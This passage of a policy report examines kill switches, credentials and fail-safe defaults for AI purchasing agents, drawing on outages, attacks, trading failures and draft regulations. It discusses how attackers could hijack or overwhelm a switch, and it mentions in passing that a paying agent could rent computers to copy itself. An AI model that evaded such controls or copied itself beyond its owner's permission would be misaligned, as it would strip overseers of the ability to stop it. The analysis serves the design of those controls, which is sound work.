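The detector is worthwhile only if it prevents losses greater than the cost of stopping honest agents. If each harmful agent would otherwise have spent €500, the detector saves €49,500, or €49.50 for each honest agent it stops. A missed delivery and an hour of the owner's time could easily cost a small firm more than that. The detector is easier to justify if harmful agents can do damage beyond their spending limits, for instance by buying stolen passwords.

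A second check reduces mistakes if it uses different evidence. If it confirms 95% of the harmful agents and clears 95% of the honest ones, the issuer stops 94 harmful agents and 50 honest ones. The improvement is smaller if both checks use the same data, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

The card issuer could also lower an agent's limit before stopping it. At the first alarm, it might cut the remaining limit from €500 to €50 and block payments to new suppliers. The 99 harmful agents could then spend at most €4,950 between them, while the harmless ones could still buy a few boxes of paper. The issuer would stop an agent completely only after the second check. Lowering limits in stages works well against overspending but does little against an agent that causes harm with a €12 purchase.

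A stop should also be as narrow as the evidence allows. If a software update introduced the fault, the command can name that version and leave older copies running. A business that blocks agents as a class can't be this selective. After seeing unintended purchases and account changes, United Airlines announced on 11 November 2026 that it would block unauthorised third-party agents, according to Biometric Update. The vendor Indicio objects that such a block shuts out a loyal customer's agent along with a hijacker's. However, a narrow command misses any copy that has the same fault under another version number.

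People make these mistakes too. The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2020) mentions an accidental revocation that caused Macs to block some old HP printer software. Apple's earlier list of revoked certificates could take two weeks or more to reach every Mac, but by 2020 a revocation could take effect within minutes, which stops malicious software sooner but also spreads errors just as quickly.

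### When the status server goes down

When a user opens an app on a Mac, the computer checks with a server at Apple whether the developer's certificate is still valid. This is much like a shop's live query about an agent. On 12 November 2020, many users could not open their apps. In its incident report, Apple (2020) says that the disruption lasted from 11:54 to 13:43 Pacific time and estimates that it affected about 60% of traffic to its certificate status services. The fault was in the content delivery network, the machines around the world that pass on the servers' answers, and the servers themselves were healthy. Apple's monitoring did not cover all regions properly, and the first alarm came 52 minutes after the trouble began.

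Apple had designed the check to fail open, meaning that apps opened unchecked if a Mac had no internet connection. But LWN, a news site for programmers, explains that Apple's servers were up but not responding correctly, so the Macs did not treat the check as failed and the apps would not start. A shop's rule for outages therefore has to cover slow and garbled answers as well as missing ones. For example, it could count the status as unknown if no valid answer arrives within two seconds.

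Apple made two fixes that would also suit a status service for agents. It added outside delivery networks so that one network's failure would no longer cut off the whole service. It also let Macs store answers for longer, because a separate error had interfered with storing them, according to iPhone in Canada's *Apple Responds to macOS Privacy Concerns*. Stored answers would let a shop keep working through a short outage, but revocations would take effect more slowly.

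This case closely resembles agent payments. Legitimate software depended on a live check run by one company, and it stopped working when the check did. The main difference is that failing open is riskier for payments. A Mac that skips one check will usually open a harmless app, but a shop that skips one may send €480 of toner to a fraudster.

### The draft's rule for an unreachable switch

Sharif takes the opposite approach to Apple, treating an agent as revoked when its kill-switch address is unreachable. An intruder who had taken over the purchasing agent therefore couldn't keep buying by blocking its connection to the switch. But anyone who can disable the address can also disable the agents. An attacker would need only enough traffic to overwhelm the server, not a password or signing key. If a provider uses one address for 10,000 agents, a single attack would stop them all. Indicio makes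 a similar complaint about central lists of agents, because the agents go down whenever the list does.

Recovery could take much longer than the outage. The draft does not make clear whether an agent that stopped only because its address was unreachable may resume once the address is reachable again, or needs a new certificate like any other halted agent. If it needs a new certificate, a ten-minute outage would leave 10,000 firms waiting for one.

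The draft also doesn't specify where the platform should test the address from. A provider might be able to reach its own server over an internal network when the owner, who is outside that network, cannot. The switch would then pass the test, and the owner would discover the fault only when she tried to use it. Tests from several outside locations would reveal the problem.

A softer rule could keep most of the protection. The agent's provider could issue a signed permission every 15 minutes from three separately hosted addresses, and the card issuer could cut the agent's limit to €20 if none arrived. An intruder who blocked the connection would have at most 15 minutes at the full limit. An attacker who overwhelmed all three addresses would restrict 10,000 firms to small purchases, but only until the next permission arrived. The card issuer would have to handle far more messages and would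 need its own safe default in case it stopped receiving them.

### Fail-open and fail-closed, payment by payment

A shop or card issuer does not need one rule for every payment. Failing open costs less, on average, when

*p × L < (1 − p) × C*,

where *p* is the probability that the payment comes from a revoked agent, *L* is the loss if such a payment goes through, and *C* is the cost of refusing an honest one. Suppose that a wrongful refusal costs €5. If one payment in 10,000 comes from a revoked agent, failing open is cheaper for any payment up to almost €50,000. If the share is one in 20, it is cheaper only up to €95.

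The normal share is unreliable during an outage. The bank should assume a higher share whenever an attacker might have caused the outage so that revoked agents could pay.

The type of payment matters as much as its size, because some payments are easier to undo. A card issuer and the firm's suppliers might use these defaults for the purchasing agent:

| Payment while the agent's status is unknown | Default | Reason |
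|---|---|---|
| Up to €20 to a usual supplier | Allow, up to €50 in total | The possible loss is small |
| €84 of paper that ships tomorrow | Accept, then check again before shipping | The shop can still cancel |
| €450 to a new supplier | Hold until the owner approves it | Nothing in the firm's history supports the order |
| Instant transfer or stablecoin payment | Refuse | The firm may never recover the money |
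| Monthly phone bill of the usual amount | Allow | A missed payment could cut off the phones |
| Refund to the firm's card | Allow | The money returns to the firm |

The card issuer is a good choice to keep the shared counter for the €50 total, as long as its payment system does not depend on the same equipment as the status server. When the server returns, the shops can recheck the orders they accepted and cancel those that have not shipped.

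### An attacker who takes over the switch

An attacker who steals the right administrator's login can switch off agents without breaking into any of them. A similar attack hit Stryker, a medical technology company, in March 2026. Stryker managed its office computers and phones through Microsoft Intune, which can also erase devices remotely. TechTarget's *CISA urges companies to bolster Microsoft Intune systems after Stryker cyberattack* reports a finding by the security group Cisco Talos that the attackers had probably gained access to Stryker's Intune console. They then reportedly used its remote-wipe function, so they needed no destructive software of their own. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) cites public reports that they wiped thousands of devices.

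A control over many agents could be stolen in the same way, and the damage might extend far beyond one company. Deactivating an agent deletes no data, so the damage would be easier to repair, at least if the command suspended credentials instead of revoking them permanently. An extortionist could still demand money to restore the agents, or a competitor could stop a retailer's purchasing before its busiest week. A thief who can reactivate agents could also restart one that had been stopped for stealing, so an order to restart agents needs at least as much protection as an order to stop them.

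After the attack, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recommended giving each administrator only the access they need, using login methods that resist phishing, and requiring a second administrator to approve high-impact actions, according to AABB's *CISA Urges Stronger Endpoint Security Controls Following Cyberattack on Stryker* (2026). For payment agents, one administrator might be allowed to stop a single firm's agent but need a colleague's approval to stop more than 100. This approval adds little protection if the colleague accepts every request without reading it, or if the first administrator can create a new administrator account and use it to approve the request.

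Two-person approval also takes time. If 10,000 faulty agents each spend €0.50 a second, they spend €5,000 a second in total, and a five-minute search for a second administrator could cost €1.5 million. It would be better to let one person pause the agents for 15 minutes, after which they restart unless a second person has confirmed the pause. An attacker with one login could then stop the agents for at most 15 minutes, as long as the same account can't renew the pause.

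Automatic expiry carries the opposite risk, because faulty agents start buying again after 15 minutes if nobody can reach the second administrator. The agents should therefore return with a low limit, such as €20, that applies until somebody confirms or cancels the stop.

### Many firms lose a service together

Agents that appear independent may have credentials that all depend on the same one. This was true of Firefox add-ons, small programs that add features to Mozilla's browser. Firefox accepts an add-on only if it has a valid signature. Mozilla's *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* (2019) explains that each of more than 15,000 add-ons had its own certificate, but nearly all of those certificates depended on one shared certificate. When the shared certificate expired on 4 May 2019, almost all the add-ons stopped working.

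Mozilla knew the shared certificate would expire and had already generated a replacement, but had not foreseen that the expiry would disable add-ons for millions of users (Saint-Andre and Miller, *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report*, 2019). According to Mozilla's *Add-Ons Outage Post-Mortem Result* (2019), an earlier change had turned off the check on individual add-on certificates, which caused confusion about whether Firefox still checked the shared one. Mozilla's tests did not cover expiry.

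The damage was limited because each copy of Firefox checked its add-ons about once every 24 hours, at a different time from other copies, so Mozilla was able to suppress the check in some browsers before they ran it. The full repair took longer because the key needed to sign a new certificate was in an offline device that an engineer had to drive to. Mozilla began sending out a fix in less than nine hours, and most users received it within another 6 to 12 hours. Mozilla sent the fix through a system built for research studies, so it missed people who had switched that system off. Some users lost data from their add-ons.

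A network of agent credentials could fail in the same way. The small firm's certificate might have six months left, but shops would refuse it if the issuer's own certificate expired tonight. The repair would probably be harder, because Mozilla controlled the browser that made the check, but an issuer cannot change the software of thousands of shops. The issuer should keep a list of every certificate whose expiry could stop agents, start using each replacement well before the old one expires, and have a way to reach shops when its normal service is down.

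In July 2024, DigiCert, a large issuer of website certificates, had to revoke tens of thousands of them because it had left out an underscore in one method of checking that customers controlled their websites' addresses. Industry rules gave it 24 hours. Rowley's *DigiCert* (2024), an incident report for browser makers, puts the number of affected certificates at 83,267. Many customers missed the notice, and some mistook it for phishing. CISA's *DigiCert Certificate Revocations* (2024) warned that websites and services might be temporarily unavailable, and DigiCert (2024) said that some operators of critical infrastructure could not replace all their certificates in time without interrupting services.

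One customer, Alegeus Technologies, went to court and, about 20 hours after DigiCert sent the notice, obtained a temporary restraining order that barred DigiCert from revoking Alegeus's certificates. According to CA/B Forum's *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025), a presentation to the industry body that sets the rules, Alegeus argued that revocation would block access to healthcare accounts and expose it to penalties and lawsuits, that the error was DigiCert's, and that a seven-day delay would do DigiCert no harm. In response, the presentation states that customers must agree to immediate revocation when the rules require it. It also quotes a warning that customers might use such orders "en masse" to get around security controls.

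DigiCert first tried to give extra time only to customers in exceptional circumstances, but it had not planned for exceptions, and judging them overwhelmed its staff. It then gave everyone up to five days and finished revoking the website certificates on 3 August. It attributed the general delay to the effect of revocation on critical services, not to the court order.

The episode resembles a recall of agent credentials after the issuer failed to check operators properly. It is a weaker guide to an emergency, because an agent that is spending money by the second is a more immediate danger than a flaw in an old check, and a court would have more reason to let the issuer act. Still, an issuer may be unable to switch agents off if too many hospitals or shops depend on them. It would do better to decide in advance which operators provide essential services, and what low transaction limits their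 agents could keep during a recall.

Automatic replacement would help with recalls that do not involve suspicious agents. An issuer's server can signal that a credential needs early renewal, and the operator's software can then fetch a new one. DigiCert promised to support such a signal, although Rowley reports that some customers with automated systems still could not replace their certificates within 24 hours. One participant in the public discussion of the incident argued that DigiCert should have revoked the certificates before telling anyone. That would have left no time for a lawsuit, but hospitals would also have been unable to prepare.

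### Linked transactions left half finished

Stopping an agent between two related payments can cause a loss that either completing or cancelling the purchase would have avoided. Suppose the purchasing agent has paid a €120 deposit for printed boxes and is about to pay a courier €60 to collect them. If the owner's bank stops the agent then, the printer still makes the boxes, nobody collects them, and the firm may lose its deposit.

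A far larger case shows why a fast stop matters and how much it can leave unresolved. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a US broker, began using new software to send customers' share orders to the market. A technician had not installed it on one of eight servers, which still held old code. That code could no longer detect when an order was complete, so it kept trading. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), the server turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes.

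Knight had warnings and a limit, but neither stopped the trading. Its systems sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. The account that held the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block an order. The main monitoring tool depended on people noticing problems, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

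Staff then searched for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new software from the seven servers that had it. Those servers then began running the old code too, which made the problem worse. The SEC found that Knight had given its technical staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

When the trading stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 other companies without owning them, and would have to buy them back. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay a further $12 million to settle the agency's first case under a rule on market access.

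Like a faulty purchasing agent, Knight's software spent its operator's money quickly, with no person approving each transaction. A €500 limit enforced by the card issuer would have contained the same kind of fault. But Knight owned all eight servers and could have disconnected them itself, without asking shops, banks or an issuer to act. Shares are also easy to sell, even if only at a loss, while a firm may find no buyer for boxes with its name on them.

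The remedy for agents is to decide beforehand what happens to unfinished purchases. A record kept outside the agent could list each commitment, with its payee, its remaining cost and a way to undo it. If the agent is faulty, ordinary software could make the listed payments, such as the €60 for the courier, and refuse all others. If a thief may have taken over the agent, the software should pay nothing until the owner has read the list, because the thief could have added false commitments.

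The order of the agent's steps also matters. If it can reserve a courier without charge, it should do so before paying a non-refundable deposit, so that a stop between the two steps costs the firm nothing.

### Rehearsals and a manual fallback

Mozilla and Knight both learned during an emergency how their systems behaved. An issuer could find out earlier by deactivating a few test agents at real shops and measuring how long the last shop takes to refuse them. It should also practise restoring them, since a shop that has stored the status "revoked" may go on refusing an agent after the issuer has reinstated it. To avoid an expiry like Mozilla's, the issuer could run a test system with the clock set several months ahead.

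Rehearsals can also cause accidents. In October 2011, Knight Capital used test data in a weekend disaster exercise. One of its trading desks was still using that data when the market opened on Monday, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Test agents should have transaction limits of about one euro and credentials that live systems can recognise as tests.

The firm needs another way to buy essentials, even if the switch works well. The simplest fallback is for the owner to order by hand with her own card, which keeps working if the bank suspends only the agent's payment token. She needs the suppliers' logins and a record of what the agent has already ordered, so a copy of both should be kept somewhere other than the agent's computer. This may be enough for a firm that places a dozen orders a week. A company whose agents place thousands a day could not replace them with staff at short notice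 and would have to choose which orders matter most.

A fallback could instead let the owner override a failed check. Apple's *Safely open apps on your Mac* describes an "Open Anyway" button for apps that Apple has not checked or whose developer it cannot identify, whereas known malware is moved to the bin. The same distinction would suit payments. The owner might be allowed to approve an €84 order on her own phone while the agent's status is unknown, but not after the issuer has revoked the agent's credential. Otherwise a fraudster who had taken over the agent would only need to persuade her to approve the order.

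## Who should issue the credentials and hold the switch?

The small firm's purchasing agent can get its credential from any issuer that the shops trust. The issuer decides which agents may start trading, and whoever holds the switch can later stop them. One body can do both, as a card issuer does when it provides a payment token and later suspends it, but the technology doesn't require this.

### Five possible issuers

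The owner could ask a state agency, her bank, a card network or the AI company behind her agent to issue the credentials. She could also pick an issuer in an open federation, whose members follow common rules so that a shop can check credentials from any of them.

| Issuer | Legal certainty | Reach across borders | Competition | Power over users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | High at home, if a law defines what the credential proves | Weak without agreements between countries | Equal terms are possible, but foreign agents may need a second registration | Can exclude an agent from a whole country |
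| Bank | Fairly high for payments, under banking law and the customer's contract | Depends on whether foreign shops know the bank | Customers can change banks | Can cut the agent off from its accounts |
| Payment network | Contracts only | Wide | Few alternatives | Can exclude an agent from most card payments |
| AI or cloud company | The company's terms of service | Wide | The company may favour its own agents | Can stop the agent and its identity together |
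| Open federation | Depends on the issuer | Wide in principle | Many issuers can join | Moves to whoever decides which issuers count |

A state can decide by law what a court must accept as proof, which no company can do. But its reach is limited, because a supplier in Lyon has no duty to recognise an agent code from China or from Estonia, which has its own plan for such codes.

### China's identity codes

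China has gone furthest towards a national system. On 26 June 2026 its standards authority announced seven standards for connecting AI agents, GB/Z 185-2026. According to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026), a registration service provider would verify each agent, create an account for it, assign it a unique code and issue its credentials. Agents would then have to authenticate each other before interacting.

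The provider that issues the identity can also suspend, reactivate or revoke it, and so holds a switch. The ministry's explanation does not list grounds for suspension or mention appeals.

The standards are voluntary for now. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026), written for European companies that follow Chinese standards, reports that the authority plans to make the identity-code standards mandatory after pilot tests. Beijing's Haidian district is the first pilot zone (Ma, *Beijing Signal · 29 June 2026 · The Agent’s Architecture*, 2026). SESEC warns that every agent operating in China may soon need a code in the Chinese format, and it expects China to propose its protocols to international standards bodies. The Standardization Administration of China's *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026) lists a separate mandatory standard to be drafted,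 on basic security requirements for agent applications.

A single national register is further off. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe guidance from China's internet regulator as calling for a centralised registration platform. In the translation by AppSec Adventures (2026), a personal blog, the regulator promises only to "explore" one.

A mandatory code would settle which identifier counts in China, and a common format could help firms change vendors. But an agent that lost its code could not simply switch to another bank or network, as it could under a voluntary scheme.

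### "Birth certificates" for US government agents

PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (August 2026) covers remarks that were narrower than its headline, which made it sound as though the US might be planning something similar. At a conference, Doug Cossa, chief information officer of the US intelligence agencies, was talking about agents that handle information in government systems.

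He was concerned that these agencies normally give each user as little access as possible, while an independent agent may need a great deal. He wanted to start with a common identity system, which the government does not have across its agencies. Breaking Defense's *Agentic AI turning Zero Trust cybersecurity ‘on its head’* (2026) describes the requirement as essentially a digital birth certificate for people, devices and agents. Cossa's office planned to begin pilots in the autumn.

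The speech created no legal duty and did not concern payments. It covered the easiest case, in which the organisation that issues the credential also runs the systems that check it. The comparison with a birth certificate is also imperfect for a purchasing agent, because a birth certificate records where somebody came from, while a supplier needs to know what the agent may do today.

### Singapore's Know Your Agent protocol

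Singapore's plan leaves more of the decision to banks. On 19 November 2026 Chia Der Jiun, head of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), announced a common "know your agent" protocol that builds on the authority's July white paper on runtime checks. According to The Straits Times' *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details*, a bank would learn who the agent is, whom it represents, what authority and mandate it has, where it comes from and how reliable it is. The bank would then set its own terms and give the agent a dedicated secure channel.

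The name echoes "know your customer", the identity checks that the law requires banks to do, but the law does not require the new protocol. The Business Times' *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds* calls it "proposed" and reports that MAS will help to develop it. Chia also left open who is responsible when an agent exceeds its instructions.

Since each bank decides for itself, one might allow the purchasing agent €500 a week, another €50, and a third nothing. The owner can change banks if she dislikes the limit. That protection would disappear if every bank bought its reliability ratings from the same company, because one bad rating would exclude the agent everywhere. A developer with a new product and no record of past payments could also find it hard to get a good rating.

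### Card networks and AI companies

Ten weeks before Chia's speech, Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Ant International had begun work on a Know-Your-Agent framework. Biometric Update's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* reports that the framework would link each agent to a validated operator, cardholder or organisation. The companies would share certification requirements and keep monitoring agents after approval. The framework is private and has no legal force, although the companies are working through a platform that MAS convened.

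Payment networks have the widest reach, since one approval could let the purchasing agent pay at shops in many countries. The danger is that a few companies agree on which agents deserve trust. The Straits Times' *Payment firms Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up* reports that each will keep its own approval and risk processes, which reduces the danger because a developer that Visa rejects could still apply to Mastercard. Separate processes would help less if the networks shared their alarms and acted on them automatically.

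AI and cloud companies already issue credentials for agents, and Bengio and colleagues give several examples. Google Cloud ties an agent's identity to the environment it runs in, so a stolen credential does not work elsewhere. Alibaba Cloud sells an identity service for agents, and OpenAI signs the web requests that its ChatGPT agent sends. These companies are well placed to confirm which software is running. However, they would be vouching for their own products, and a firm that moved to another provider might lose its agent's identity and trading history.

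### Open standards, and who picks the trusted issuers

An open federation avoids dependence on one issuer. Proof, an identity company, has launched x401, a protocol that lets a website request evidence of who authorised an agent, whichever issuer the evidence comes from. Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability* reports that Proof intends to submit x401 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards. Proof also supplies the first live service that can answer these requests, so it has a commercial interest in the protocol's success.

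In an open system, businesses still have to choose which issuers to trust. A stationer cannot investigate 200 issuers and would probably accept whichever ones its payment company recommends. That would give payment companies the power that browser makers used when they stopped trusting DigiNotar.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report includes "traceable identity" among ten principles for managing agents. Under this principle, agents should have unique, verifiable identifiers and non-transferable credentials with limited scope and lifetime. The report divides the work among several parties instead of choosing one. Model developers supply evidence about the model, agent developers build the system that issues credentials, deployers manage those credentials, and cloud platforms tie them to the place where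 the agent runs.

The Consensus is not binding. It describes its main report as "not a policy document" and its companion report's findings as exploratory. Some contributors work for companies that would issue credentials, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so their agreement is better evidence that the scheme is practical than that it is fair.

For the purchasing agent, a combination of state and bank is probably best. The state already keeps the company register and can confirm that the firm exists. The bank has already identified the owner and can issue the agent's credential in a format that other banks and networks accept. The owner could then change banks without losing proof of who she is.

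### A switch for the customer

The most detailed proposal for a customer's switch comes from India, though it was not written for AI agents. On 23 November 2026 the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) published draft rules against payment fraud. Panda (2026), in *RBI looks to arm customers with a 'stop switch' for digital payments*, explains that customers could use the switch through a branch, cash machine, phone line, website or app. The switch would immediately stop them from making payments, creating new payment mandates or registering the account with another payment app, but they could still receive money.

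Existing recurring payments, loan instalments and bank charges would continue, so customers who switch off their accounts in a panic would not miss an electricity bill. But if a rogue purchasing agent set up a €30 monthly mandate for printer ink from the firm's bank account in March, and the owner used the switch in April, the ink payments would also continue. A switch for agents could usefully include a list of every mandate created in the previous 90 days, with a button to cancel each one.

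The switch would also block her own payments, because it doesn't distinguish them from the agent's. This makes it useful in an emergency when someone cannot tell which device or program is at fault, but poorly suited to a firm that only wants to stop its purchasing agent. The draft has other controls that suit agents better, including daily limits for each payee and an overall limit across all digital channels.

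None of this is in force. The RBI is accepting comments until 14 December, and the proposed start date is 1 July 2027, or earlier if a bank chooses, according to IANS's *RBI proposes ‘Stop Switch’ for bank customers to block digital payments* (2026).

Business Today reports that the idea came partly from Singapore. In February 2022, the bank OCBC let customers freeze their own accounts, after criminals had used fake text messages to steal about S$13.7 million from its customers. The Monetary Authority of Singapore and the banks' association announced similar switches for the industry that June. All of these switches were meant for people who had been tricked, and were introduced years before AI agents began making purchases.

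### A switch for the firm

Another RBI draft, from June 2026, does concern AI. It would require banks and other institutions that the RBI regulates to be able to immediately override, suspend or deactivate any AI model they use, Business Today reports. They would remain fully accountable for models they buy from others. The requirement would cover an agent that a bank runs for itself, but would not give the bank a way to deactivate the small firm's agent, which belongs to a customer.

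Stock markets have had such rules for longer. Since January 2018, EU rules have required investment firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on any or all trading venues. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order. Without that record, it would have to cancel all its orders to stop one faulty program. Trading venues must also have a kill function, for use when a firm cannot cancel its own orders or after an authority suspends the firm.

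US rules are less specific. The SEC's 2010 market access rule, which the agency enforced against Knight Capital, requires brokers to block orders above preset financial limits before they reach the market, but it does not prescribe a single kill switch. The US derivatives regulator proposed one for automated trading in 2015 but withdrew the proposal in 2020.

These trading rules cover algorithms whether or not they use AI. They also show the limits of any such switch. It can cancel open orders, but completed trades stand, as do approved card payments.

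### A switch for the whole market

The boldest version of the switch would stop every firm's agents together. In June 2026 Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, raised this possibility for AI agents that trade in financial markets, because many agents might react to the same event in the same way and make a crisis worse. The Bank is running simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to learn which designs cause this herding. Breeden suggests in *Agents of change* (2026) that such work could also explore whether markets need guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches.

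In the speech, Breeden neither proposed a rule nor claimed a power, and acknowledged that trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks, such as research. Breeden named different problems with payments by agents, including consent, liability and the risk that companies build "walled gardens" that work only with their own partners. A British parliamentary committee had accused the Bank and the financial conduct regulator of a "wait-and-see approach" to AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*.

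Stock exchanges already have market-wide circuit breakers. In the US, a fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 share index normally halts trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends it for the day. The halt applies to everyone, so nobody has to identify the trader responsible. A general halt to payments would also stop wages and food purchases, so whoever holds a payment switch has to choose which agents to block, and could choose wrongly or abuse the power.

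| Measure | Who holds the switch | Legal status | Does it concern AI agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBI stop switch | Bank customer | Draft, planned for July 2027 | No, though it would stop an agent that pays from the account |
| Singapore account freeze | Bank customer | Available since 2022 | No |
| RBI duty to deactivate models | Bank or other regulated institution | Draft | Only AI that the institution uses |
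| EU kill functionality | Investment firm, with a backup at the trading venue | In force | Only if they trade in financial markets |
| US market access rule | Broker | In force, with no named kill switch | Only if their orders go through the broker |
| Bank of England idea | Undecided | A speech | Yes, but trading agents only |

No measure in the table gives a central body the power to deactivate other people's payment agents.

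### The case for central power

A card network with the power to deactivate many firms' agents at once would be faster than the firms acting separately. Suppose a bad update makes 10,000 purchasing agents each spend €0.50 a second, up to a €500 limit (all figures illustrative). If the firms take half an hour to notice, every agent reaches its limit and the firms lose €5 million. If the card network stops all the agents after two minutes, each has spent €60 and the total is €600,000.

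A central body can also spot a fault or fraud spread across many agents, which no single firm could see in its own records. Individual firms may react badly under pressure, or have no one on duty. Breeden considers it unrealistic to rely on a person to oversee every action an agent takes, and it is just as unrealistic to expect a small firm to watch its agent all night.

The argument is strongest for short stops in response to a spreading fault. It does not justify a permanent power to decide which agents may trade, because investigators who have a week to act do not need a switch that works in two minutes.

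### Misuse and exclusion

Governments have used payment controls against political opponents and protesters. In February 2022 Canada invoked emergency powers against people who were protesting Covid rules by blocking central Ottawa and several border crossings. Banks had to freeze the accounts of those involved without a court order, and they froze about 280 accounts containing roughly C$8 million. The government defended the measure as a way to end an unlawful blockade without force. In 2024 a federal court ruled that the use of emergency powers had been unreasonable, and that the freezes breached the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches because the emergency order set no objective standard for freezing an account.

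A switch for agents would make such a measure easier. Banks had to match names to accounts one at a time, whereas a register that links every agent to its operator would let the authority find the agents of everyone on a list in seconds. The switch might also make the measure look mild, since the authority could claim that it had stopped only software. But a firm that does all its purchasing through agents would be affected almost as much as if its accounts had been frozen.

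Private companies can exclude people without help from a government. In December 2010 Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks after it published US diplomatic cables, although no court had convicted it of anything. An Icelandic company that processed the donations sued Visa's local partner for breach of contract and won in Iceland's supreme court in April 2013, more than two years after the block began.

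Commercial motives are harder to detect, because a company can present almost any exclusion as a security measure. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, alleging that Perplexity's shopping agent used customers' accounts without identifying itself. Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying a competitor. Amazon had a legitimate interest in knowing who was on its website, but it also had a commercial interest in keeping Perplexity out, because it has its own AI shopping assistant. Credentials would settle whether the agent had identified itself, but Amazon could still refuse it access.

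A firm that loses access this way may have little recourse. EU law gives consumers a right to a basic bank account, but nobody has a right to have an agent approved. The firm could go back to ordering by hand, but its competitors could still use agents to compare prices overnight.

### Testing the safeguards

Suppose the network stops all 10,000 agents in response to a false alarm. The small firm needs to learn what happened, get its agent running again and perhaps recover its costs. Six safeguards could help, though each has weaknesses.

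*Published grounds* for deactivation make abuse of the switch easier to recognise. Stock-market halts are a good example, because anyone can check whether an index has fallen by 7%. Publishing exact thresholds for fraud, however, would show criminals how to stay just below them. The network could publish the general grounds, such as a stolen key or a faulty software version, and give the thresholds only to an independent auditor. The grounds should not include "public interest" or "reputational risk", because either could cover almost anything.

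A bank or other issuer cannot always give notice before it deactivates a credential, because a warned thief would spend the remaining money at once. EU payment law offers a sensible compromise. It lets a bank block a card or similar payment instrument only if the contract allows it, and only for security, suspected fraud or credit risk. The bank must tell the customer why, beforehand if possible and otherwise immediately afterwards, unless this would undermine security or break the law. An agent's card token should have the same protection if it counts as a payment instrument. The law would not cover an identity credential from an AI company or a state registry, so those issuers need an equivalent rule.

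Time limits prevent an emergency measure from becoming permanent through neglect. The network might stop the agents for an hour on its own authority and for a day with an outside official's approval. A longer stop would need approval from a court or tribunal. The network could get around these limits by issuing a new order every hour, so the rule should also require new evidence for each order.

An *appeal* is useful only if it is decided before the damage is done. The company that processed WikiLeaks donations won after the donors had moved on, and a small firm with empty shelves can't wait two weeks, let alone two years. A tribunal couldn't hear 10,000 separate appeals in an afternoon, but it could hear one case about the faulty version and apply the result to every copy. Biometric Update reports that the American Arbitration Association and its partners have introduced a protocol that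 attaches the terms of a sale, the governing law and the method of resolving disputes to an agent's transactions. A similar record could name the body that hears appeals against a stop. An arbitrator chosen by contract could not overrule a government, so appeals against state orders must go to a court.

*Compensation* affects how readily the network uses the switch. In the example above, stopping a real fault after two minutes saves €4.4 million. If a false alarm costs each firm €50 in late deliveries and wasted time, it costs €500,000 in total. With *p* as the probability that the fault is real, the stop is worthwhile when

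*p* × €4.4 million > (1 − *p*) × €500,000,

which is true when *p* is above about 10%. The network should therefore act on evidence that would be far too weak in court. But if it pays for missed fraud and never for false alarms, it has reason to stop the agents at 1%.

India's draft creates a similar imbalance. Banks could count as negligent if they fail to offer a round-the-clock way to report fraud or do not act promptly on complaints, according to Republic World's *RBI Proposes ‘Stop Switch’ To Block All Outgoing Payments*. Its examples of negligence are failures to prevent fraud, not needless blocks. A fixed payment of, say, €10 a day for each wrongly stopped agent would restore some balance. If 10,000 agents were wrongly stopped, the network would owe €100,000 a day, which would give it a reason to correct mistakes quickly but would probably not deter it from acting on a serious alarm.

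Rules for reactivation have to keep thieves from undoing a stop but let honest firms resume. Mint's *RBI proposes new rules to protect bank accounts from fraud* (2026) reports that customers would have to authenticate themselves before turning the Indian switch off, and that banks could add a cooling-off period. The delay would give a customer time to think if a fraudster is on the phone urging her to restore her account. It should not apply after a network's false alarm, because the network made the mistake and the firm has already waited.

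Several parties may also stop the same agent for different reasons. The owner might switch it off on Monday because it is buying too much toner, and the network might stop it on Tuesday because of a stolen key. If the network could set the agent back to "active" on Wednesday, it would cancel the owner's decision too. Each stop should therefore stay in force until the party that ordered it lifts it, its time limit passes or an appeal succeeds. The agent should resume payments only when no stops remain.

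## Can control over payments restrain operators who do not cooperate?

The owner of the small firm wants to be able to stop her purchasing agent, so she registers it and gives it its own payment token. Other operators may not register their agents, because they don't want the trouble or have something to hide. Those agents have no credential to revoke, but they may still need money, which a bank or card network might be able to cut off.

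### Denton's argument

Peter Denton set out this idea in September 2025 in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog. He works in the Bank's payments operations, but the post gives his own view and not necessarily the Bank's.

Many proposals for controlling AI concentrate on the chips that developers need to train large models. Denton looks instead at what happens after training, when a model can become far more capable because somebody gives it tools, such as a web browser. He treats access to money as one of these tools. His argument has four premises:

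1. Agents need money to act at scale. An agent that can pay can hire people, rent computers on which to copy itself, or buy advertising.
2. Money moves through a few institutions, such as large banks, card networks and the systems that carry payment messages.
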